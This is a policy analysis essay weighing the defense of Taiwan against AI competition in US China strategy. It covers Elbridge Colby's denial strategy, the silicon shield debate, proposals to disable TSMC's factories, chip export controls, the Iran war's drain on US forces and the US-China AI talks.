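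Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that protecting TSMC's factories cannot justify American intervention against a nuclear power. He worries that the Arizona investment may work as a "large bribe" that draws the US into a war. In the long run, the investment seems likely to have the opposite effect, because the more chips Arizona makes, the less the US would lose if China took Taiwan. But Goldstein may be right about the next few years, when the Arizona plants will still need packaging and research from Taiwan.

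Colby's case does not depend on settling any of this. If TSMC moved every factory to Arizona, Taiwan would still sit in the middle of the first island chain, and its fall would still make other members of the coalition doubt American promises. The House committee also makes the geographic case separately from the economic one, quoting a Naval War College expert who argues that China could use Taiwan to turn the southern flanks of Japan and South Korea. Chips add to Colby's argument by making Taiwan more valuable as both a partner and a prize. But politicians who tell voters that Taiwan matters because of its chips may find it harder to explain why it still matters once those chips are made in Arizona.

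### The silicon shield

The phrase "silicon shield" dates from 2000, when the journalist Craig Addison used it in the *International Herald Tribune*. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) explains the idea that chips were to Taiwan what oil was to Kuwait, a resource so important that the US would intervene to protect it. In this version, the prospect of fighting the United States deters China. China later came to rely on TSMC too, which suggested a second version, a form of deterrence by punishment in which China holds back because a war would wreck its own electronics industry.

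David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations (not the Trump adviser of the same name) rejects the second version in *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* (2023). He points out that China wanted Taiwan before semiconductors existed, and says it would want it just as much if it were "a poor, agrarian society". McKinney replies that what China would lose by invading still matters, however old its motive is. He argues that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years and has not invaded because it would have lost more than it gained, and that chips now add to what it would lose.

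McKinney's logic is right, but it only shows that chips might matter a little. He concedes that the effect is marginal and hard to measure. It is also shrinking, because export controls already keep many of TSMC's best chips out of China, so China has less access to lose in a war.

The first version depends on whether Washington would fight. Chips may make that somewhat more likely, but Taiwan would be taking a risk by counting on it. Fan (2026) reported in *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* that the former White House official David Feith called Taiwan's role in AI irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. Feith also warned against underinvesting in asymmetric defense, meaning relatively cheap weapons suited to fighting a larger attacker.

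### How the shield could become a target

China might attack Taiwan to take the factories. In 2022 Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist, called for seizing TSMC to secure China's industry. But Chinese regulators are now considering whether to bar companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign factories, including TSMC's, to make their advanced chips. Hsiao argues that this would be a strange policy for a government that planned to capture those factories. She concludes that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance to Washington more than its importance to Beijing.

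China might also attack to deprive the US of chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick begin with the American lead in AI, which rests largely on better chips, nearly all of them made in Taiwan. Export controls deny China the same chips. If Chinese leaders believed that the US was about to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps through AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks, they could cut off the supply to slow the US down. They would have a reason to act early, because cutting off Taiwan's chips would achieve less once factories in Arizona could meet more of America's needs.

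Hsiao's evidence does not rule this out. A China that makes its own chips has less reason to capture TSMC, but it would also lose less if TSMC stopped working. China could stop production without seizing and holding anything, so a denial defense could defeat an invasion and still leave the factories in ruins. China could hit them with missiles, or cut the island's fuel supply, since a chip plant needs steady power and Taiwan soon ran out of natural gas in the CSIS blockade games.

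Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress that politics will remain Beijing's main consideration, and that Chinese leaders may think American claims about advanced AI are overblown. China has also narrowed the AI gap since they wrote in August 2025, and a country that is only months behind has less reason to risk a war. Starting a war with the US just to delay its AI companies would be an extraordinary risk. The AI race seems more likely to affect the timing of an attack that China was already considering for other reasons.

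### Broken Nest and Colby's posts

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, possibly using an automatic mechanism, and that the US help evacuate the engineers. Taiwan could also aim missiles at chip factories in China, while the US and its allies prepared to cut off chip exports. As a precedent, they cited Sweden's threat to destroy its iron ore mines in the Second World War to deter Nazi Germany. In the earlier formula, destroying the factories would lower V by removing a prize and raise C by cutting off chips that China needs. They thought that no single penalty would be enough, but that several together might be.

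The paper's strategy is nearly the opposite of Colby's. McKinney and Harris believed that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the US intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections had told them that China aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected the US and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. But the defenders usually won CSIS's 2023 invasion game, though at great cost, which suggests that McKinney and Harris gave up on denial too early.

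Colby nonetheless agrees with them about the factories. In May 2023 he posted that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched", according to Data Center Dynamics. He added that the choice was "not just a Taiwanese decision". In 2024 he wrote that disabling or destroying TSMC was "table stakes" if China was taking over the island. He also argued that if Taiwan seemed unwilling to destroy the company, China would see weak resolve and become more likely to invade, according to Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict*. Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien also told Semafor that the US and its allies would never let China have the factories (*The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades*, 2023).

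Colby wrote these posts before he joined the Pentagon in 2025, and they are not official policy. They mostly concern what to do if denial fails. He wants to keep China from profiting from a conquest, which is different from arguing that the US should defend Taiwan because of its chips.

The idea was unpopular in Taiwan. In 2023 its defense minister said that Taiwan would not let the US blow up TSMC. Sacks thinks such talk helps Chinese propagandists portray Taiwan as an American pawn and makes Taiwanese people less willing to resist. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's military would need advanced chips for its missiles during the war. Flournoy objected that destroying TSMC would damage the world economy. McKinney replies that an invasion would already have caused enormous damage.

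That is a reasonable answer to Flournoy, but it does nothing for Taiwanese morale. The automatic trigger would also be hard to design. It would have to be certain enough to convince Beijing but immune to false alarms and hacking, and someone would have to decide whether a blockade counts as an invasion.

### Could China run captured factories?

If China seized Taiwan, it probably could not run TSMC's most advanced factories at first. They depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the finest circuits, and on equipment from American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Sacks argues that without these companies' support, China could not maintain the existing machines, let alone keep up with competitors. China would also need TSMC's engineers, many of whom might flee or refuse to help.

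The machines could also be switched off remotely. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML can do this to its most advanced ones, and that the Dutch government had rehearsed it. McKinney prefers this to explosives, partly because there is less risk of triggering it by accident. But the signal has to reach Taiwan, which relies on 15 undersea internet cables that China might cut before invading, so he wants Taiwan to have a robust satellite connection.

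McKinney doubts that a lack of foreign parts would stop China forever. Chinese engineers achieved more with an older generation of lithography machines than many observers expected, and they could study captured equipment for years. Even TSMC, with all its suppliers and staff, takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of chips and bring it into volume production, so China would gain little from the factories during the war. The stronger reason to disable the machines would be to limit what Chinese engineers could learn from them in the 2030s.

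### Whose AI would suffer more?

Losing TSMC's factories in Taiwan would probably hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. In 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the US bought 92 percent of its leading-edge chips from TSMC in Taiwan. Chinese companies get some Taiwanese-made chips through permitted sales and smuggling, but they also have domestic chips, which are difficult to produce in large numbers and less efficient.

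As an invented example, suppose the US has 40 units of compute and adds 20 a year, 18 of them from Taiwan, while China has 8 units and adds 4 a year, 2 of them from Taiwan. If nothing interrupts the supply, after two years the US has 80 units and China has 16, a ratio of five to one. If Taiwan's factories stop today, each country adds only 2 units a year, and after two years the US has 44 units and China has 12, a ratio of less than four to one. The US keeps a smaller lead because existing data centers keep running. If factories outside Taiwan already supplied half of America's new chips, the US would have 60 units to China's 12, and the ratio would still be five to one. Moving production therefore protects the American lead even if Taiwan falls. The effects of a real war would be harder to calculate, since sanctions and blocked shipping could also cripple China's own chipmaking.

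Colby's posts concern a situation in which China is already taking the island. By then, the US could get Taiwanese chips only if Beijing agreed to sell them, so destroying the factories would harm American AI much less than it would today. Threatening before an invasion to destroy them is harder to justify. The threat might help to deter Beijing if it wanted TSMC's chips for itself, but if its aim was to slow American AI, the US and Taiwan would be promising to help it do that.

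## Which should come first in US policy toward China, AI or the defense of Taiwan?

By Colby's reasoning, the US armed forces should put the defense of Taiwan first. His reasoning is less useful for setting the priorities of the government as a whole, because private companies pay for most AI development and because nobody can hold a lead in AI the way an army holds an island. The war with Iran has taken more resources from the defense of Taiwan than AI has.

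### Colby's ranking rule

In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Colby warned of a "Lippmann Gap", a mismatch between what the US tries to achieve and the resources and political will it has. The US cannot fight several major wars at once, and rebuilding its arms industry will take years. Colby therefore wanted the US to rank demands by the urgency of the threat and the importance of the interest at stake. Taiwan ranks high on both. In *Statement of The Honorable Elbridge Colby, Under Secretary of War for Policy*, Colby (2026) called an effective denial defense along the first island chain "the primary focus of the U.S. armed forces".

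The rule doesn't settle cases where the two tests disagree. Someone could reasonably think that AI matters more than Taiwan in the long run but a war might come sooner. Colby's answers suggest that he would weigh timing heavily, since slow remedies are little use against a threat that is "here and now". That favors missiles that can arrive by 2028 over AI research that might produce results in 2035. But it would favor AI if a decisive advance seemed likely within a year or two, so applying the rule to AI requires a forecast of AI progress.

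A ranking also matters only when two goals compete for the same resource. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. If Congress spent an extra $10 billion on AI, it would add about 1.5 percent to that total. The same money could buy about 3,300 long-range antiship missiles at roughly $3 million each, or seven times the stock that ran out in the first week of the CSIS invasion game. Factories could not build that many quickly, so much of the money would have to go into expanding them. But the missiles depend on government funding, because private companies won't buy them.

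### Why some would put AI first

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called winning the AI race a national security imperative. President Trump wrote in the plan that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the US was in a race and should win it, EurAsian Times' *U.S.-China Tech Race* reported.

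*AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from the advisory firm American Global Strategies, defends the plan at length. It argues that nuclear weapons and precision missiles changed warfare, but that AI can change the economy, intelligence and diplomacy as well. Countries that fall behind would depend on foreign technology and be open to coercion. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, also expects the first nations to build powerful AI to gain a strategic advantage, according to The Daily Signal. Some Democrats hold similar views. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, calls technology, including biotechnology and clean energy, "the central front" in the competition with China.

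The best case for putting AI first resembles Colby's argument, though its supporters base it on the Action Plan rather than on his book. Colby wants to defend Taiwan to keep China from dominating Asia. But if Chinese AI became so productive, and so deeply embedded in Asian economies, that China's neighbors depended on it too heavily to defy Beijing, China might dominate Asia without invading anyone, even if Taiwan were successfully defended.

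This could happen, but it would probably be slower and easier to reverse than a conquest. A government that regrets relying on Chinese models can switch to others at some expense, but it has no similar option once Chinese troops have landed.

### Why others would put Taiwan first

Colby bases his ranking on the danger that a war could start before slower investments produce results. Crabtree (2026), in *The importance of being Elbridge*, cites *The Strategy of Denial* and agrees that the US should put the Indo-Pacific and Taiwan above everything else. But Crabtree writes about deterrence, carriers and missiles, and does not use Colby's book to argue about AI.

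Another argument for putting Taiwan's defense first is that the AI effort depends on it, since the US would lose its main source of advanced chips if China took the island. Advances in AI do much less for Taiwan's defense, because a better American chatbot doesn't help until someone turns the underlying technology into a working weapon or planning tool.

One argument for putting AI first is that competition in AI is already under way, whereas a war over Taiwan may never happen. Colby himself says war is not inevitable. He could answer that the chance of war is low only as long as the US keeps preparing for it, which is plausible but hard to test.

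### Is there a race to win?

*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, published in The Cipher Brief, argues that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold gives anyone a permanent advantage. The US military needs models that it has tested and integrated into its systems, rather than the newest ones, and its certification process can take more than a year. The article criticizes the "denial" of chips to China but does not mention Colby.

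In the podcast *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Colin Kahl, who held Colby's job under Biden, discusses several races: to build the best models, use AI in the economy, spread it abroad and adopt it in government, especially in national security. He adds a race to the bottom, which he thinks both countries should avoid. He thinks the US is ahead in building models, but that most of the other races are much closer or China is winning them. He also points out that people in Washington agree on competing with China but not on what the competition should achieve.

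Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends planning for eight possible futures, defined by the answers to three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans, or level off for a long time? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? Is China racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate? If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and China is racing, Washington would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and might consider a new Manhattan Project. If breakthroughs are easy to copy, protecting networks and infrastructure matters more than being first.

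This is sensible advice when informed people disagree so much. But a plan for eight futures could become a list of everything worth having, which Colby's rule is supposed to prevent. The advice also gives some support to defending Taiwan, because the island's location and chip factories would matter in most of the eight futures. The clearest exception is a future in which one country reaches superintelligence first and can then overcome any ordinary military defense.

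### Does denial work for technology?

Colby applies denial to territory. Extending it to AI would mean using export controls to keep China from building the most powerful AI, much as antiship missiles would keep it from taking Taiwan.

The comparison fails first because an invasion force has to cross the strait, where the defender can sink it, while a Chinese AI company has many routes to a better model. It can use American chips in another country's data centers, buy smuggled ones, make do with Chinese chips or train its model on an American model's answers. Elbaum considers that last method, distillation, a major reason the gap has narrowed despite the controls. On one popular leaderboard, the best American model's advantage fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in 2026.

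In July 2025, CNAS (2025) expected the gap between the best American and Chinese AI models to widen as chip controls took effect, if technical trends held. Kahl estimated the gap at about six months that November, and The Cipher Brief estimated it at two to three months by early May 2026. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. These estimates use different measures, but none of them suggests that the controls have stopped China from following closely.

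The gap in compute is much larger. Kahl estimated that the US or American companies had about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China about 15 percent. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), Sam Bresnick reports that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity its American competitors would produce. So the controls probably do limit how much AI China can run, even if they do little to stop it from building a good model. Bresnick calls them "a delaying tactic" that gives the Pentagon time. He also notes that computer vision often doesn't need advanced chips. That matters for Taiwan because China could build drones that recognize ships or missile launchers without Nvidia's best products.

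The second difference is that AI progress is gradual. China either holds Taiwan's key territory or it doesn't, but a six-month lead in AI can be worth very little or a great deal. Suppose AI capability, measured on an invented scale, doubles every year. A country six months ahead then has about 1.4 times its rival's capability. If AI starts improving itself and capability doubles every month, the same lead gives it 64 times its rival's capability. People who put AI first tend to expect something like the second case, while The Cipher Brief's argument depends on something closer to the first, and Colby's theory offers no way to tell which is right.

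The third difference is that AI has no agreed status quo. Taiwan governs itself today, and an invasion would be an obvious attempt to change that. In AI, the US and China improve their models every few months and neither has accepted a limit, so it's unclear what a defender would be defending.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, offers a different theory of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this theory, if one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centers. Because each state expects this, none should make such a bid.

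This is a kind of deterrence by denial, since it works by making the project fail. But it reverses Colby's burden of escalation. In the Taiwan Strait, China would have to attack first and then decide whether to widen a failing war. Under Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's theory, the state that wants to stop a rival has to attack first, perhaps on the rival's soil. It may also have misjudged the purpose and progress of the training run it is attacking, which is harder to identify than an invasion fleet. The theory also implies that an open American drive for AI dominance could invite Chinese sabotage.

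Colby's limited aims may apply to AI better than his method does. He told the Senate that the US does not need to dominate Asia, only to keep others from dominating it. An AI policy built on the same idea would aim to keep China from ever using AI to coerce the US or its allies. That would require a lot of work to secure power grids, military networks and other likely targets, but not a permanent lead on every benchmark.

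The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), released on August 18, comes close to this in places. It applies deterrence by denial to "technological resilience", meaning that critical systems have backups and keep working, so an attack achieves little. The White House seeks "clear technological superiority" under water and in space but only "competitive advantage" in military AI. It also wants to lead in AI more generally, so that a breakthrough elsewhere does not surprise the US. The strategy does not credit Colby with the denial language, which is much older than his book.

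### What the Pentagon ranked first

Colby's influence is much clearer in the *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) from the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name. The strategy promises "a strong denial defense" along the first island chain to reinforce deterrence by denial. It mentions AI once, as a technology that could help American factories produce more weapons. Hegseth issued a separate AI strategy the same month, so the single mention doesn't mean the Pentagon was neglecting AI. But it does show that Colby's office could set out a denial defense without giving AI a special role.

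The new National Defense Strategy does not mention Taiwan. Roque, in *Pentagon policy head faces Senate questions over NDS*, reported that Senator Wicker listed this among its flaws and said that the strategy obscured the Chinese threat. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* interprets the omission as part of a careful effort to leave Trump room for diplomacy, and notes that a denial defense along the island chain would still cover the Taiwan Strait. CSIS's reading is more natural, since a defense with a gap there would make little sense.

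China also ranks second in the strategy, behind defense of the US homeland and the Western Hemisphere. CSIS calls this a marked shift from 2018, when competition with China and Russia was the main priority. Colby disputes that the change was so radical, saying in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Elbridge Colby* that the 2018 strategy had put the homeland first too.

### The war with Iran

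The war with Iran tested these priorities within weeks. The strategy had assigned primary responsibility for deterring Iran to Israel and the Gulf states, with limited American support. On March 3, three days after the war began, Colby defended the strategy before the Senate Armed Services Committee. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, called it "already obsolete", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lawmakers grill top Pentagon policy official* (2026). Colby replied that destroying Iran's missiles, drones and navy served American interests.

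The next day, at the Council on Foreign Relations, he argued that the strategy was meant to give the president options for operations like this one. He said US forces had the equipment they needed but conceded that in some areas "we are not where we need to be". His answer was a proposed $1.5 trillion defense budget, more arms production and greater spending by allies. Increasing arms production and allied spending is slow, which is why he insisted on priorities in the first place.

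By August, the war had visibly weakened the US military presence in Asia. The USS *George Washington* left for the Gulf, and Crabtree wrote that the US again had no aircraft carrier in Asia. He added that the war had used up long-range missiles that Admiral Paparo badly needed. Heydarian (2026), in *Elbridge Colby's S. China Sea Reassurance Deepens Manila's Trilemma*, also wrote that the US had diverted a carrier and reduced military exercises with South Korea.

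Colby was touring Southeast Asia at the time. In Manila he said that the US was not leaving Asia but was "digging in" (Reuters, *US not disengaging from Asia, seeks 'partners, not protectorates,' says Pentagon official*, 2026). He also rejected reports that US forces were stretched, telling his audience, "Please don't be misinformed" (Defense News, *Colby pushes back on dwindling stockpile reports amid Southeast Asia tour*, 2026). A carrier can return within weeks, so its absence may not matter much. The missiles are a bigger problem because they take years to replace and a denial defense would run out of them first.

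An expert at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, had criticized the strategy for ranking threats while implying that the US could deal with all of them at once, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The war made that criticism look right. The war doesn't refute Colby's rule, which was a reason not to use scarce missiles on a lesser threat. But Colby doesn't decide when the US goes to war, and he has publicly defended the president's decision.

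### Chip controls and the talks with Xi

The administration has not consistently put AI first either. It loosened controls on advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, after China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many weapons. Former officials from Trump's first term called an earlier loosening "a strategic misstep", according to Phenomenal World (2025). Bresnick thinks the policy may give up a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. Supporters of looser controls argue that sales keep China dependent on American technology, but Bresnick replies that Beijing will keep subsidizing its own chipmakers whatever Washington sells. As of June 2026, China had not approved imports of the H200.

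People who want AI to come first disagree about whether to deny China chips, so giving AI the highest priority doesn't commit anyone to that policy. American Global Strategies opposes broad chip controls because it thinks American companies need foreign customers and China will soon have substitutes. It would keep controls only for narrow security risks.

The looser chip controls are poor evidence of what Colby thinks about AI, because his part in these decisions is limited. The Commerce Department writes the main export rules. By law, Colby's office supervises the Pentagon's activities and policies on export controls. But in the Department of War's *Unifying the Department's Arms Transfer and Security Cooperation Enterprise to Improve Efficiency* (2025), Hegseth ordered the Defense Technology Security Administration to move from Colby's office to the Pentagon's acquisition office. MeriTalk's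 *DOD Consolidates Defense Tech Security Sales Authority* explains that this agency manages the Pentagon's rules on transferring defense-related technology abroad. The Department of War (2026) announced in February that the move was complete. Colby's office kept responsibility for strategic direction.

Trump and Xi have also begun to discuss AI directly. In September 2026 the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans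 must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

These talks are where AI and Taiwan could compete as priorities. At the Council on Foreign Relations event in March, its president, Michael Froman, noted that Beijing wanted Washington to say it "opposes" Taiwanese independence, not just that it doesn't support it. Colby answered that the Pentagon was not trying to change traditional policy. But Trump could be tempted to offer China softer language on Taiwan in return for AI guardrails, or more chips in return for calm in the Taiwan Strait. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs warns that even the possibility of the US trading away its chip controls gives allies less reason to enforce their own.

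By Colby's logic, a concession on Taiwan would usually be worse than one on chips. Washington can stop selling chips, although it cannot recover those already delivered. If Japan and the Philippines concluded that the United States would trade away its commitments, a later president would find regaining their trust much harder than stopping chip sales.
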